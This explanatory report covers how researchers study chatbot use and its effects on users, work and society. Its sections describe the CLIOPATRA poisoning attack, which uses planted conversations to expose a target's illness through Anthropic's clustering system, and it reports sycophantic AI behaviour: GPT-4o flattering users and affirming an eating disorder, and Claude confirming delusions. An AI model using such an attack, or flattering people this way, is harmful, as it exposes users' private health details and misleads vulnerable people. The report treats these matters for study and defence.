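OpenAI starts with a list of categories and counts how many messages belong in each. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 for *How People Use ChatGPT* and picked one message from each. A tool called Privacy Filter first removed personal details. Five classifiers, each a language model with written instructions, then labelled the message, and the researchers saw only the labels. One classifier marked whether the message was about paid work, another assigned it one of 24 topics, and the most detailed sorted it into one of 333 categories, nearly all of them work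 activities from a US government list.

A message like "10 more" can be impossible to classify without the user's previous message, such as a request for things to do with teenagers. OpenAI therefore gives the classifier up to ten earlier messages, each cut to 5,000 characters.

OpenAI has published regular updates under the name Signals since 20 February 2026. The first version of Signals used 100,000 messages a month, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026.

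| | Anthropic Insights | OpenAI's 2025 study and Signals data on individuals |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | A whole conversation | One message, with up to ten earlier ones |
| Categories | Usually formed from the answers, though researchers can also set them | Set in advance |
| Left out of the data | Team, Enterprise and API customers, in the 2024 paper | Business, enterprise and education plans; people who opted out of model training; people who gave an age under 18; deleted conversations; closed or banned accounts |

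The 2025 study also left out people who used ChatGPT without logging in.

Most of these exclusions protect people who have not agreed to take part or cannot agree, but they limit what researchers can learn about society from the data. Signals leaves out banned accounts and under-18s, so nobody can use it to estimate how much misuse there is or to learn what teenagers ask. Neither Anthropic's 2024 results nor these OpenAI figures cover employees on business plans or people who use the model through another firm's product, such as a bank's customer-service chat. OpenAI publishes separate data, called Enterprise Signals, on how organisations use its products. People who opt out of training may also differ from those who don't, for example by discussing more sensitive matters.

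Different categories and samples also make the companies' figures hard to compare. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages were about computer programming, while an earlier Anthropic study found that 33% of work-related Claude conversations were. In July 2025, just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages asked for technical help of any kind, including mathematics and data analysis, so the gap is still about threefold when only work use is counted. Much of that gap probably exists because the two products have different users. Someone who studied only Claude would greatly overestimate how much people in general use chatbots to write code.

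### Errors in the questions and the answers

A badly worded question can spoil a whole study, because the model applies it to every conversation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's researchers rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. Three outside groups that used Anthropic's system in spring 2026 could not do this, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review each time. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

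WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude normally gets, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld all results for one question from the University of Oxford's group because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had distorted them. OpenAI also used WildChat to compare its classifiers with human judges, so the classifiers may be more or less accurate on ordinary ChatGPT messages than that comparison suggests.

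Some questions force the model to find something wrong. If researchers ask "What mistake did Claude make in this conversation?", the model will name one even if Claude made none. In Dana's case, it might answer that Claude "weakened the user's political message", although she had asked for a calmer letter. If it gave similar answers about a few hundred other letters, the results would include a group about Claude suppressing political speech. Anthropic advises researchers to offer "nothing notable" as an answer, or to select the relevant conversations first with a separate classifier.

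The descriptions can make small problems sound serious. The system's instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which is sensible for a safety team that would rather read false alarms than miss a real case. Claude also tends to identify a problem when asked about harm. Anthropic found that ordinary legal guidance could be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". A group's title tends to reflect its most worrying conversations, so a typical conversation in the group may be harmless.

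The accuracy figures from 2024 don't apply here because they come from questions about conversation topics. Anthropic warns that the study did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, and that nobody should cite the figures for such results. This matters for societal impact assessment because researchers mostly want to know whether a model misled, flattered or upset people. Flattery is harder to judge than topic, which is usually clear from the text, because judging it requires an opinion about what the user needed to hear.

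The size of a group is also a poor measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and small differences in wording can split one topic across several groups. Roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but each conversation goes into only one group. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for counting and open-ended groups for finding out what each category contains. OpenAI's method is better suited to measuring how common a use is, but it can't reveal a use that isn't on its list of categories.

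### Why rare problems produce mostly false alarms

Even with a well-worded question, a model will sometimes flag a problem that isn't there. These false positives have little effect on estimates of common problems, but can badly distort estimates of rare ones.

Suppose researchers analyse 250,000 conversations, and the model encourages a user's belief in a false conspiracy theory in one out of 1,000. A classifier catches 90% of these cases but also wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations.

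| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| No problem | 4,995 | 244,755 | 249,750 |
| Total | 5,220 | 244,780 | 250,000 |

Only 225 of the 5,220 flagged conversations, or 4.3%, contain the problem, and the rest are false alarms. If the researchers reported the share of all conversations that were flagged as the problem's rate, their figure would be 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate.

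In general, if a share *p* of conversations has the problem, the classifier catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then:

share of flags that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is much smaller than *f*, most flagged conversations are false alarms, however high *s* is. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% would still leave slightly more false alarms than real cases. Even with the 2% rate, the classifier would do well on a common topic. If 10% of conversations were about building websites, it would report 10.8%.

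Researchers could subtract the expected false alarms, but they would have to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If they thought it was 2.1% when it was really 2%, the correction would remove all the real cases from the estimate. To measure a 2% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, staff would need to check about 75,000 harmless conversations by hand, which is the kind of reading the system was built to avoid.

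A second check of the flagged conversations is more practical. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about two thirds of the conversations flagged both times would be real cases. But a similar model given a similar question will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. People could do the second check better, and Anthropic's authorised staff already do this for suspected rule-breaking. Researchers studying social effects are not supposed to see the text, so a reported rate well under 1% should be treated as a lead to follow up unless they also give the false-positive rate.

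### The privacy audit

In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. About 1.5% of the model's summaries of those conversations did. None of the final group descriptions contained such details, according to an automated auditor that was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples.

These protections became more important in August 2026, when Anthropic published the group descriptions from the outside groups' studies. Before publishing, it gave the descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. The specialists identified nobody and found no breach of Anthropic's threat model, a document that lists the attacks the system should withstand. However, they linked one group to a popular open-source software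 project because its description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy breach, since it exposed no person or organisation, but said it would substantially raise the minimum group size in future studies.

The audit is good evidence that a stranger can't easily identify Claude users from the published descriptions. But in the threat model, the attacker works only from what Anthropic publishes, so the specialists did not test what someone could do by interfering with the data beforehand.

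### Planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested that kind of attack on a local copy of Anthropic's system, not the live one. The researchers built the copy and fed it public WildChat conversations along with 100 invented ones, in which people described their age, gender, symptoms and illness. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. To learn the target's illness, the attacker planted conversations intended to be grouped with the target's, so that the group's description would reveal the illness.

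The attack extracted the illness from up to 65% of the target conversations, and the answers it gave were almost always right. Minimum group sizes gave little protection because the attacker's own conversations counted towards the minimum.

The 65% figure comes from a copy of the system that used Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, although Anthropic had written the system's instructions for Claude. With Claude models, the figure was 17%. Both results come from samples of about 1,000 conversations, where an attacker can more easily reach a target with a planted group. In a sample of 100,000, with Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack succeeded against 2% of targets. The outside groups' studies used about 250,000 conversations each, so 2% is a better guide than 65% to the danger in a study of that size. Even the 2% figure applies only if the target's conversation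 is in the sample.

Annamalai and colleagues consider even 2% serious, because privacy protections are supposed to work for every user and the attacker could be certain of the answer. When they tested the automated auditor separately, it approved all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness, and gave more than half of them the top score for privacy.

The auditor uses Anthropic's scale, which measures whether a stranger could work out who someone is. The scale offers little protection against people who already know the person. A description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer, for example, deserves a fairly good score because it contains no name or address and could fit thousands of people. But a colleague who already knows the man's age and has noticed his cough could learn his diagnosis from it.

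### Is the attack practical?

Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations in a study's data, but that doing so would be too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would then have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic, form a large enough group, and get past automated and human review.

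Random sampling is the strongest of these defences. If a study included one in every 1,000 conversations, an attacker who needed 50 planted conversations in the sample would have to submit about 50,000. Even then, if the target had discussed the illness only once, her conversation would have a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample, and planting more conversations would not change that. The risk would be higher for a person who discussed the illness every day. It would also be higher for users in general if the attacker did not care whose secrets came out, but Annamalai and colleagues did not test an attack on many people at once.

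Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic's plan to admit more outside researchers weakens the company's argument, because those researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and would have a reason to tamper with it. Annamalai and colleagues also cite Anthropic's own threat reports as evidence that malicious users already send very large numbers of conversations, and they consider an audit most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most likely one.

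Anthropic replies to the concern about dishonest researchers that researchers never run the system themselves and that its staff review every study design. These safeguards would probably stop a researcher from slipping in a question designed to expose people, but not from telling a friend what the study was about. For now, the risk to any particular Claude user seems very small. The researchers are right about the audit, though, and Anthropic could settle much of the argument by letting a team like Imperial's plant conversations in a test copy of the system with as many conversations as a real study.

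### Formal privacy guarantees

Annamalai and colleagues prefer differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results so that nobody can learn much about whether any one record was in the data. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

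OpenAI uses this method for Signals with an ε of 2, which makes the factor about 7.4. Publishing more tables requires more noise, because one message can appear in many of them. OpenAI calculates that a single message can affect up to 21 sets of figures, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each. It therefore sets the noise to hide a combined change of 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87.

The guarantee covers individual messages, so it is weaker for someone who sends dozens about the same illness. Noise also distorts small numbers more than large ones. A share for the whole world barely changes, while a share for a small US state is less reliable, partly because it is also based on fewer messages.

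Tamkin and colleagues said they relied on several layers of informal protection because adding noise to a written description is much harder than adding it to a count. A research system called URANIA provides a formal privacy guarantee for a tool like Anthropic's. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked URANIA with ε set to 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Anthropic's design in the same test. With ε set to 50, up to 100% were correct.

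Those settings are far weaker than OpenAI's. An ε of 25 allows a factor of about 72 billion, which is a very weak mathematical guarantee, so URANIA's protection in the test came from the noise confusing this particular attack. Even at weak settings, URANIA's descriptions are noticeably less useful and cover fewer topics. Such methods tend to degrade results most for unusual topics, which are often what a safety team is looking for.

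A developer could avoid much of this trade-off by publishing counts with a formal guarantee and keeping most of the written descriptions internal. But outside researchers would then lose some of the detail that makes the descriptions useful, including uses nobody had thought to count.

Google has a similar system for analysing conversations in general, and Microsoft has one for health questions to its Copilot assistant. Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom works at Google, believe that planted conversations could threaten both systems, as well as the one in OpenAI's 2025 study. They did not test this, partly because the companies have not published enough detail, such as the instructions they give their models. They attacked Anthropic's system because it was the only well-documented one with strong privacy claims.

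## Studying effects on users, work and institutions

Conversation logs end when a person closes the chat, so they don't show whether a school secretary sent the letter Claude helped her write, or what she would have written without it. They also contain nothing about people who never use a chatbot. Researchers can ask about these things in surveys and interviews. They can also run experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots, so that any later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot.

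OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used logs, a survey and an experiment to study emotional use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) explains why logs alone were not enough. OpenAI had easy access to millions of natural conversations, but it did not collect basic facts such as users' gender. It also thought people should consent before anyone experimented on their emotional well-being.

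### Emotional use in ChatGPT's logs

Without reading the conversations, the researchers ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million of them. Some checked for broad signs of loneliness or dependence, and others for details such as the model calling a user "honey". The researchers also compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice mode users with the heaviest users of that mode, meaning anyone who had ranked in the top 1,000 for voice messages on a given day.

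The heaviest users showed more emotional signs on every classifier, but most of those signs came from a few people. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. A small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations, which an average across all users would not show.

OpenAI also surveyed 4,076 users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority did. The survey probably missed many of the people OpenAI most wanted to hear from, because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the website and voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

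### The randomised trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 981 people. The researchers paid participants $100 and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

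Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either of two voices ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text, by an estimated 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Voice users were also less dependent on the chatbot. These advantages faded with heavier use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

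In the ChatGPT logs, most of the classifiers found emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, however, voice did not clearly make conversations more emotional, and text conversations often had more of these signs. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

The comparison at equal time has a weakness, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. People averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Someone who spent ten minutes a day typing was therefore more unusual than someone who spent ten minutes talking, and may have been lonelier to begin with. Adjusting for time partly undoes the randomisation. It would be safer to compare everyone in their randomly assigned groups, regardless of how long they used the chatbot.

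The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely on average and also saw less of other people, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 61% did not complete the study. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change during that week.

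### Why heavy users may differ from others

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not randomise time spent, so this does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes a day, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28.

People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in socialising was −0.22. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation each accounts for, under 1% and about 5% respectively. The initial difference in socialising is therefore too small to explain the whole pattern, and Fang and colleagues also adjusted for it.

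The researchers could not adjust for events during the study. Suppose a participant's partner moves out in the second week. She sees fewer friends, feels lonelier and spends some of her empty evenings talking to ChatGPT. In the data she is a heavy user who became lonelier, but she would have become lonelier even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT may also have made her loneliness worse because she talked to it instead of ringing a friend. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the trial data.

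A trial that randomly limited the time people spend using a model could test whether heavy use makes them lonelier. Researchers might recruit heavy users who want to cut down, give a random half of them a daily limit immediately and give the rest the same limit two months later. If the first group became less lonely than the second during those two months, the limit would be the likely cause.

### Estimates of acute distress

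OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often people showed signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

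In the second row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. The annual share would also be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, but nearly 8% if they were different people each week.

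OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and warns that they may change materially. If the system wrongly flagged five users in 10,000, false alarms would make up most of the 0.07% in the first row. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, but it did not publish the rate of false alarms or of missed cases.

The figures also don't show whether using ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts. Someone who already has them may turn to ChatGPT late at night because nobody else is awake. The estimates are more useful as a rough measure of how many vulnerable people a bad answer could reach.

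### Anthropic's disempowerment study

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people less in control of their own lives. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic growth above the nature she cares about. It might also write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

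The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated this potential from none to severe in 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. It occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, but each type occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

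The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, a user had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it had written, and seemed to regret it. Some of these users complained that messages they had sent to partners or relatives did not sound like them.

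Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because a case is counted only if the user comes back to the same conversation and mentions what happened. This is a good reason to expect missed cases. False alarms, however, raise the rates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would meet that standard. The classifier meant to detect users who submitted to Claude's authority also flagged some who had ordered Claude to call them "Master".

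Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment. The ratings come only from people who chose to leave feedback, and they don't prove that users were worse off. Still, a company that judged its chatbot by user approval could miss this kind of harm or even encourage it. A better test would be to ask the same users a month later whether they were glad they took the advice.

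### Why a task is not a job

Anthropic already links surveys to usage in its research on work. In June, it published the latest Economic Index, its regular study of how people use Claude across the economy (Anthropic, 2026). In the Claude app, including its Cowork feature for longer tasks, a classifier could identify an output in 93% of conversations. Explanations made up 17% and documents or reports 15%. People handed over more of the work in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, where a typical blog post took a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of conversation in the app.

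OpenAI's Signals covers a broader public. In its launch report, OpenAI (2026) sorted messages into asking for information, telling ChatGPT to do something, and expressing a view or feeling. In the latest update, OpenAI reports that writing and technical help are more common in work messages than in others. Signals excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it probably understates work use. Even so, Chatterji and colleagues found that the non-work share of ChatGPT messages from personal accounts rose from 53% to more than 70% in the year to June 2025.

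None of this shows how many jobs AI has replaced. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* treats a job as a bundle of tasks. AI may do some of a nurse's tasks, help with others, leave many unchanged and create new ones.

Suppose a law firm has 20 paralegals who each spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week drafting documents, and AI halves that time. Each paralegal would then save six hours, or 15% of the week, so the firm could do the same work with 17 people. But if it cut its prices and attracted 18% more work, it would need all 20. The AI developer's usage logs would look much the same in both cases, because they record the drafting but not what the firm does with the time saved.

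Developers can't reliably infer people's occupations from the logs either. Managers made up 23% of the respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. When a manager uses Claude to write code, the session counts as programming.

The survey linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, which Anthropic says is slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the US. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. People who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. This may be because they had good experiences with it or because they were enthusiasts from the start. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only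 12% of respondents were women.

Employers can describe decisions that their staff never see. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring. The drop in hiring is easy to miss because a graduate who was never hired does not appear in a company's usage data or redundancy figures.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as AI agents took on more work. Anthropic is an unusual employer, and in a growing company the share of junior hires can fall while their number rises. To estimate the effect across the economy, researchers would need employment records from before and after AI spread, for occupations that use it heavily and occupations that use it little. They would also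 have to rule out other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring.

### Interviews and expectation surveys

Interviews can uncover effects that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but human interviewers can speak to only a limited number of people. Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude, asks planned questions and follows up on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that this tool held with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. An Israeli lawyer who saved time by having AI review contracts worried about losing the ability to read them alone, a concern that a log of the lawyer's AI use would not show.

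The 81,000 people interviewed all used Claude and were willing to discuss it with a chatbot, and the sample missed anyone who had tried AI and given up. A random sample of that size would measure a percentage to within about 0.3 points, but this sample was not random, and more interviews of the same kind would not fix that. People may also speak more favorably about Claude when Claude is the interviewer.

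People's descriptions of how they use AI can differ from what they do. In Anthropic's first test of the tool, with 1,250 professionals, 65% said AI mainly helped them with their work and 35% said it mainly did the work for them. The split was close to even in the company's usage data at the time. Either source could be misleading, because the two samples contained different people and a user who hands over a whole draft may spend an hour editing it afterwards.

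Anthropic has also surveyed people who don't use AI. 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey of 51,993 Americans, which Anthropic weighted to match the census on age, sex, education and race. In the survey, 64% worried that AI would take jobs. This is much better evidence of what Americans think than the interviews, but it doesn't measure actual job losses.

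*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what US adults and Anthropic's staff expect from AI, based on many of the same survey questions. It found that 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says the survey took place in August and covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It also reports that when the researchers put the answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff.

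Anthropic's staff know more about AI than most people and see new models early, but they also chose to work at an AI company, and many have a financial interest in its success. Staff and the public also do different jobs, so a programmer at Anthropic and a care worker could agree completely about AI and still give different answers about their own work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found that this link was very similar for staff and the public, which suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do and less about what would follow.

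### Education

About a fifth of the coursework conversations in the June Economic Index produced a document or report. Some of those students were probably cheating and others wanted an example to learn from. Researchers can't tell from the logs what any of them knew a month later, but schools already test students, so learning is easier to measure than most social effects.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports a randomised trial of the company's Gemini tutor. After eight weeks of teacher-led lessons, students with the tutor scored 0.26 standard deviations higher in mathematics. That gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google DeepMind equates it to more than a year of typical progress, but this comparison depends on how much students there normally learn in a year. Stronger students gained the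 most, so the tutor could raise the average while widening the gap between stronger and weaker students.

Other trials have been less encouraging. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khan Academy's lessons produced similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor, and students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

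The results differ too much to show whether AI tutors in general help or harm learning. The Sierra Leone trial is good evidence for one product in classrooms where a teacher ran the lessons, but weaker evidence for students using a chatbot alone, as many do. All three trials measured students' results. Effects on schools as institutions, such as hiring fewer teachers or no longer setting essays, would take years to appear.

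### News

Researchers outside the AI companies have done much of the public research on how AI assistants handle news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common and were serious in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. The companies have since replaced the models tested. The journalists assessed only the answers and did not test what readers believed after reading them.

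AI answers could also hurt publishers if readers are satisfied with them and don't click through to the original article. Chapekis and Lieb (2025) of the Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

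Part of that difference may come from the searches themselves. Google is more likely to show a summary when someone types a full question, and a person who asks how tall a mountain is may not have clicked on anything even without a summary. Google objected that Pew's searches did not represent its traffic. The company could show how much summaries affect clicks by hiding them from a random group of users and publishing the difference.

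Even that experiment would not measure the effect on journalism. A newspaper that loses a tenth of its visitors might sack the reporter who covers the town council, or it might find more subscribers. To find out, researchers would have to track the income, staff and coverage of publishers for years, and compare those that depended heavily on search traffic with those that did not.

### Effects that build up across a population

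*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them randomly chosen to have access to ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better on average, but those stories were also more alike. A developer that graded each story separately would have recorded the improvement but missed the similarity.

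Opinions could become more uniform without the average changing. Suppose two people rate a policy at 20 and 80 out of 100, and after a year of using the same chatbot they rate it at 40 and 60. The average is still 50. The persuasion trials described earlier report average shifts, so they could fail to detect this change. Researchers would also have to measure the spread of opinions.

Researchers would also have to randomise whole groups, because people copy one another. A student who never opens a chatbot may still pick up phrases from classmates who do. Researchers could give a chatbot to 50 schools, leave another 50 without it, and measure how similar the essays were within each school. This would give them only 100 measurements, one per school, however many students took part. They would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.56 standard deviations of the school-level scores,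 so they could easily miss a smaller effect.

If a trial gave chatbots to some schools and not others, students in the schools without them would use chatbots on their phones anyway. A more practical trial might assign different chatbots to different schools. If students' writing and opinions became more like the output of their own school's model, the model would be the likely cause. This trial would not require anyone to go without AI, but it could not detect changes that all the models caused.

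To study how chatbots change writing and beliefs across a population, researchers need records from before chatbots existed. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) tracked words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They used earlier trends to project how often each word would appear in 2024, and found that words such as "delves" appeared far more often than projected. From the size of the excess, they estimated that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. Long-running opinion polls are the nearest equivalent for beliefs, and they would be more useful if pollsters also asked people which chatbot they use and how often.

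## How findings change models, policies and launches

Effects on a whole population take years to measure, but a developer can change its product within a day on much weaker evidence. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot keeps telling unhappy users that their partners are to blame. It could add a line to the system prompt, which takes effect almost at once. It could retrain the model, which is slower but changes behaviour wherever the model runs. It could use a classifier to detect these conversations and send them to a more careful model. It could also change the product, for example by adding reminders to take a break, or rewrite its usage policy. If the problem is serious, it could limit a feature to approved users, delay a launch or withdraw a model already in use.

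### Who can order a change

Companies disclose more about who writes rules and approves launches than about who can order a retraining or a new system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's Safeguards team writes its usage policy. A small number of authorised staff can act against accounts, and Tamkin and colleagues say the company does not automatically ban people whom its usage analysis places in a suspicious group.

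At OpenAI, staff from across the company approve changes to the Model Spec. If training teaches a model to break the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model or the Spec. The company can therefore resolve a bad finding by relaxing the Spec, although outsiders can see the new wording.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out a more formal procedure for severe risks. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards and recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Peters reported in The Verge in 2024 that this committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

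Before Google DeepMind can generally release a model that reaches a critical capability level, a corporate governance body must approve the model's safety case, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences launches less directly. Anthropic says the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect board members and, over time, a majority of the board. The Trust also receives the company's risk reports every three to six months.

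### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and made it much more sycophantic, or eager to please. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

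OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how an update made its model more flattering. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. In this stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the model learns to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

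A small shift in the weights on reward signals can make training favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

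OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the update's behaviour before the full launch:

- **Offline tests**, which use prepared prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests in the launch process tracked sycophancy.
- **User ratings** came from an A/B test, in which a small number of people used the new version. They seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

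OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update was the testers' unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this "was the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem in training. Users who enjoy flattery will reward it in both training and testing, so a more sycophantic model could get better test results.

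OpenAI's decision to overrule the testers is easier to defend than its lack of a sycophancy test. The testers' concern was vague, and OpenAI does not say how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, though their work was not yet part of the launch process.

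OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model's behavior was a problem. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people while the complaints came in.

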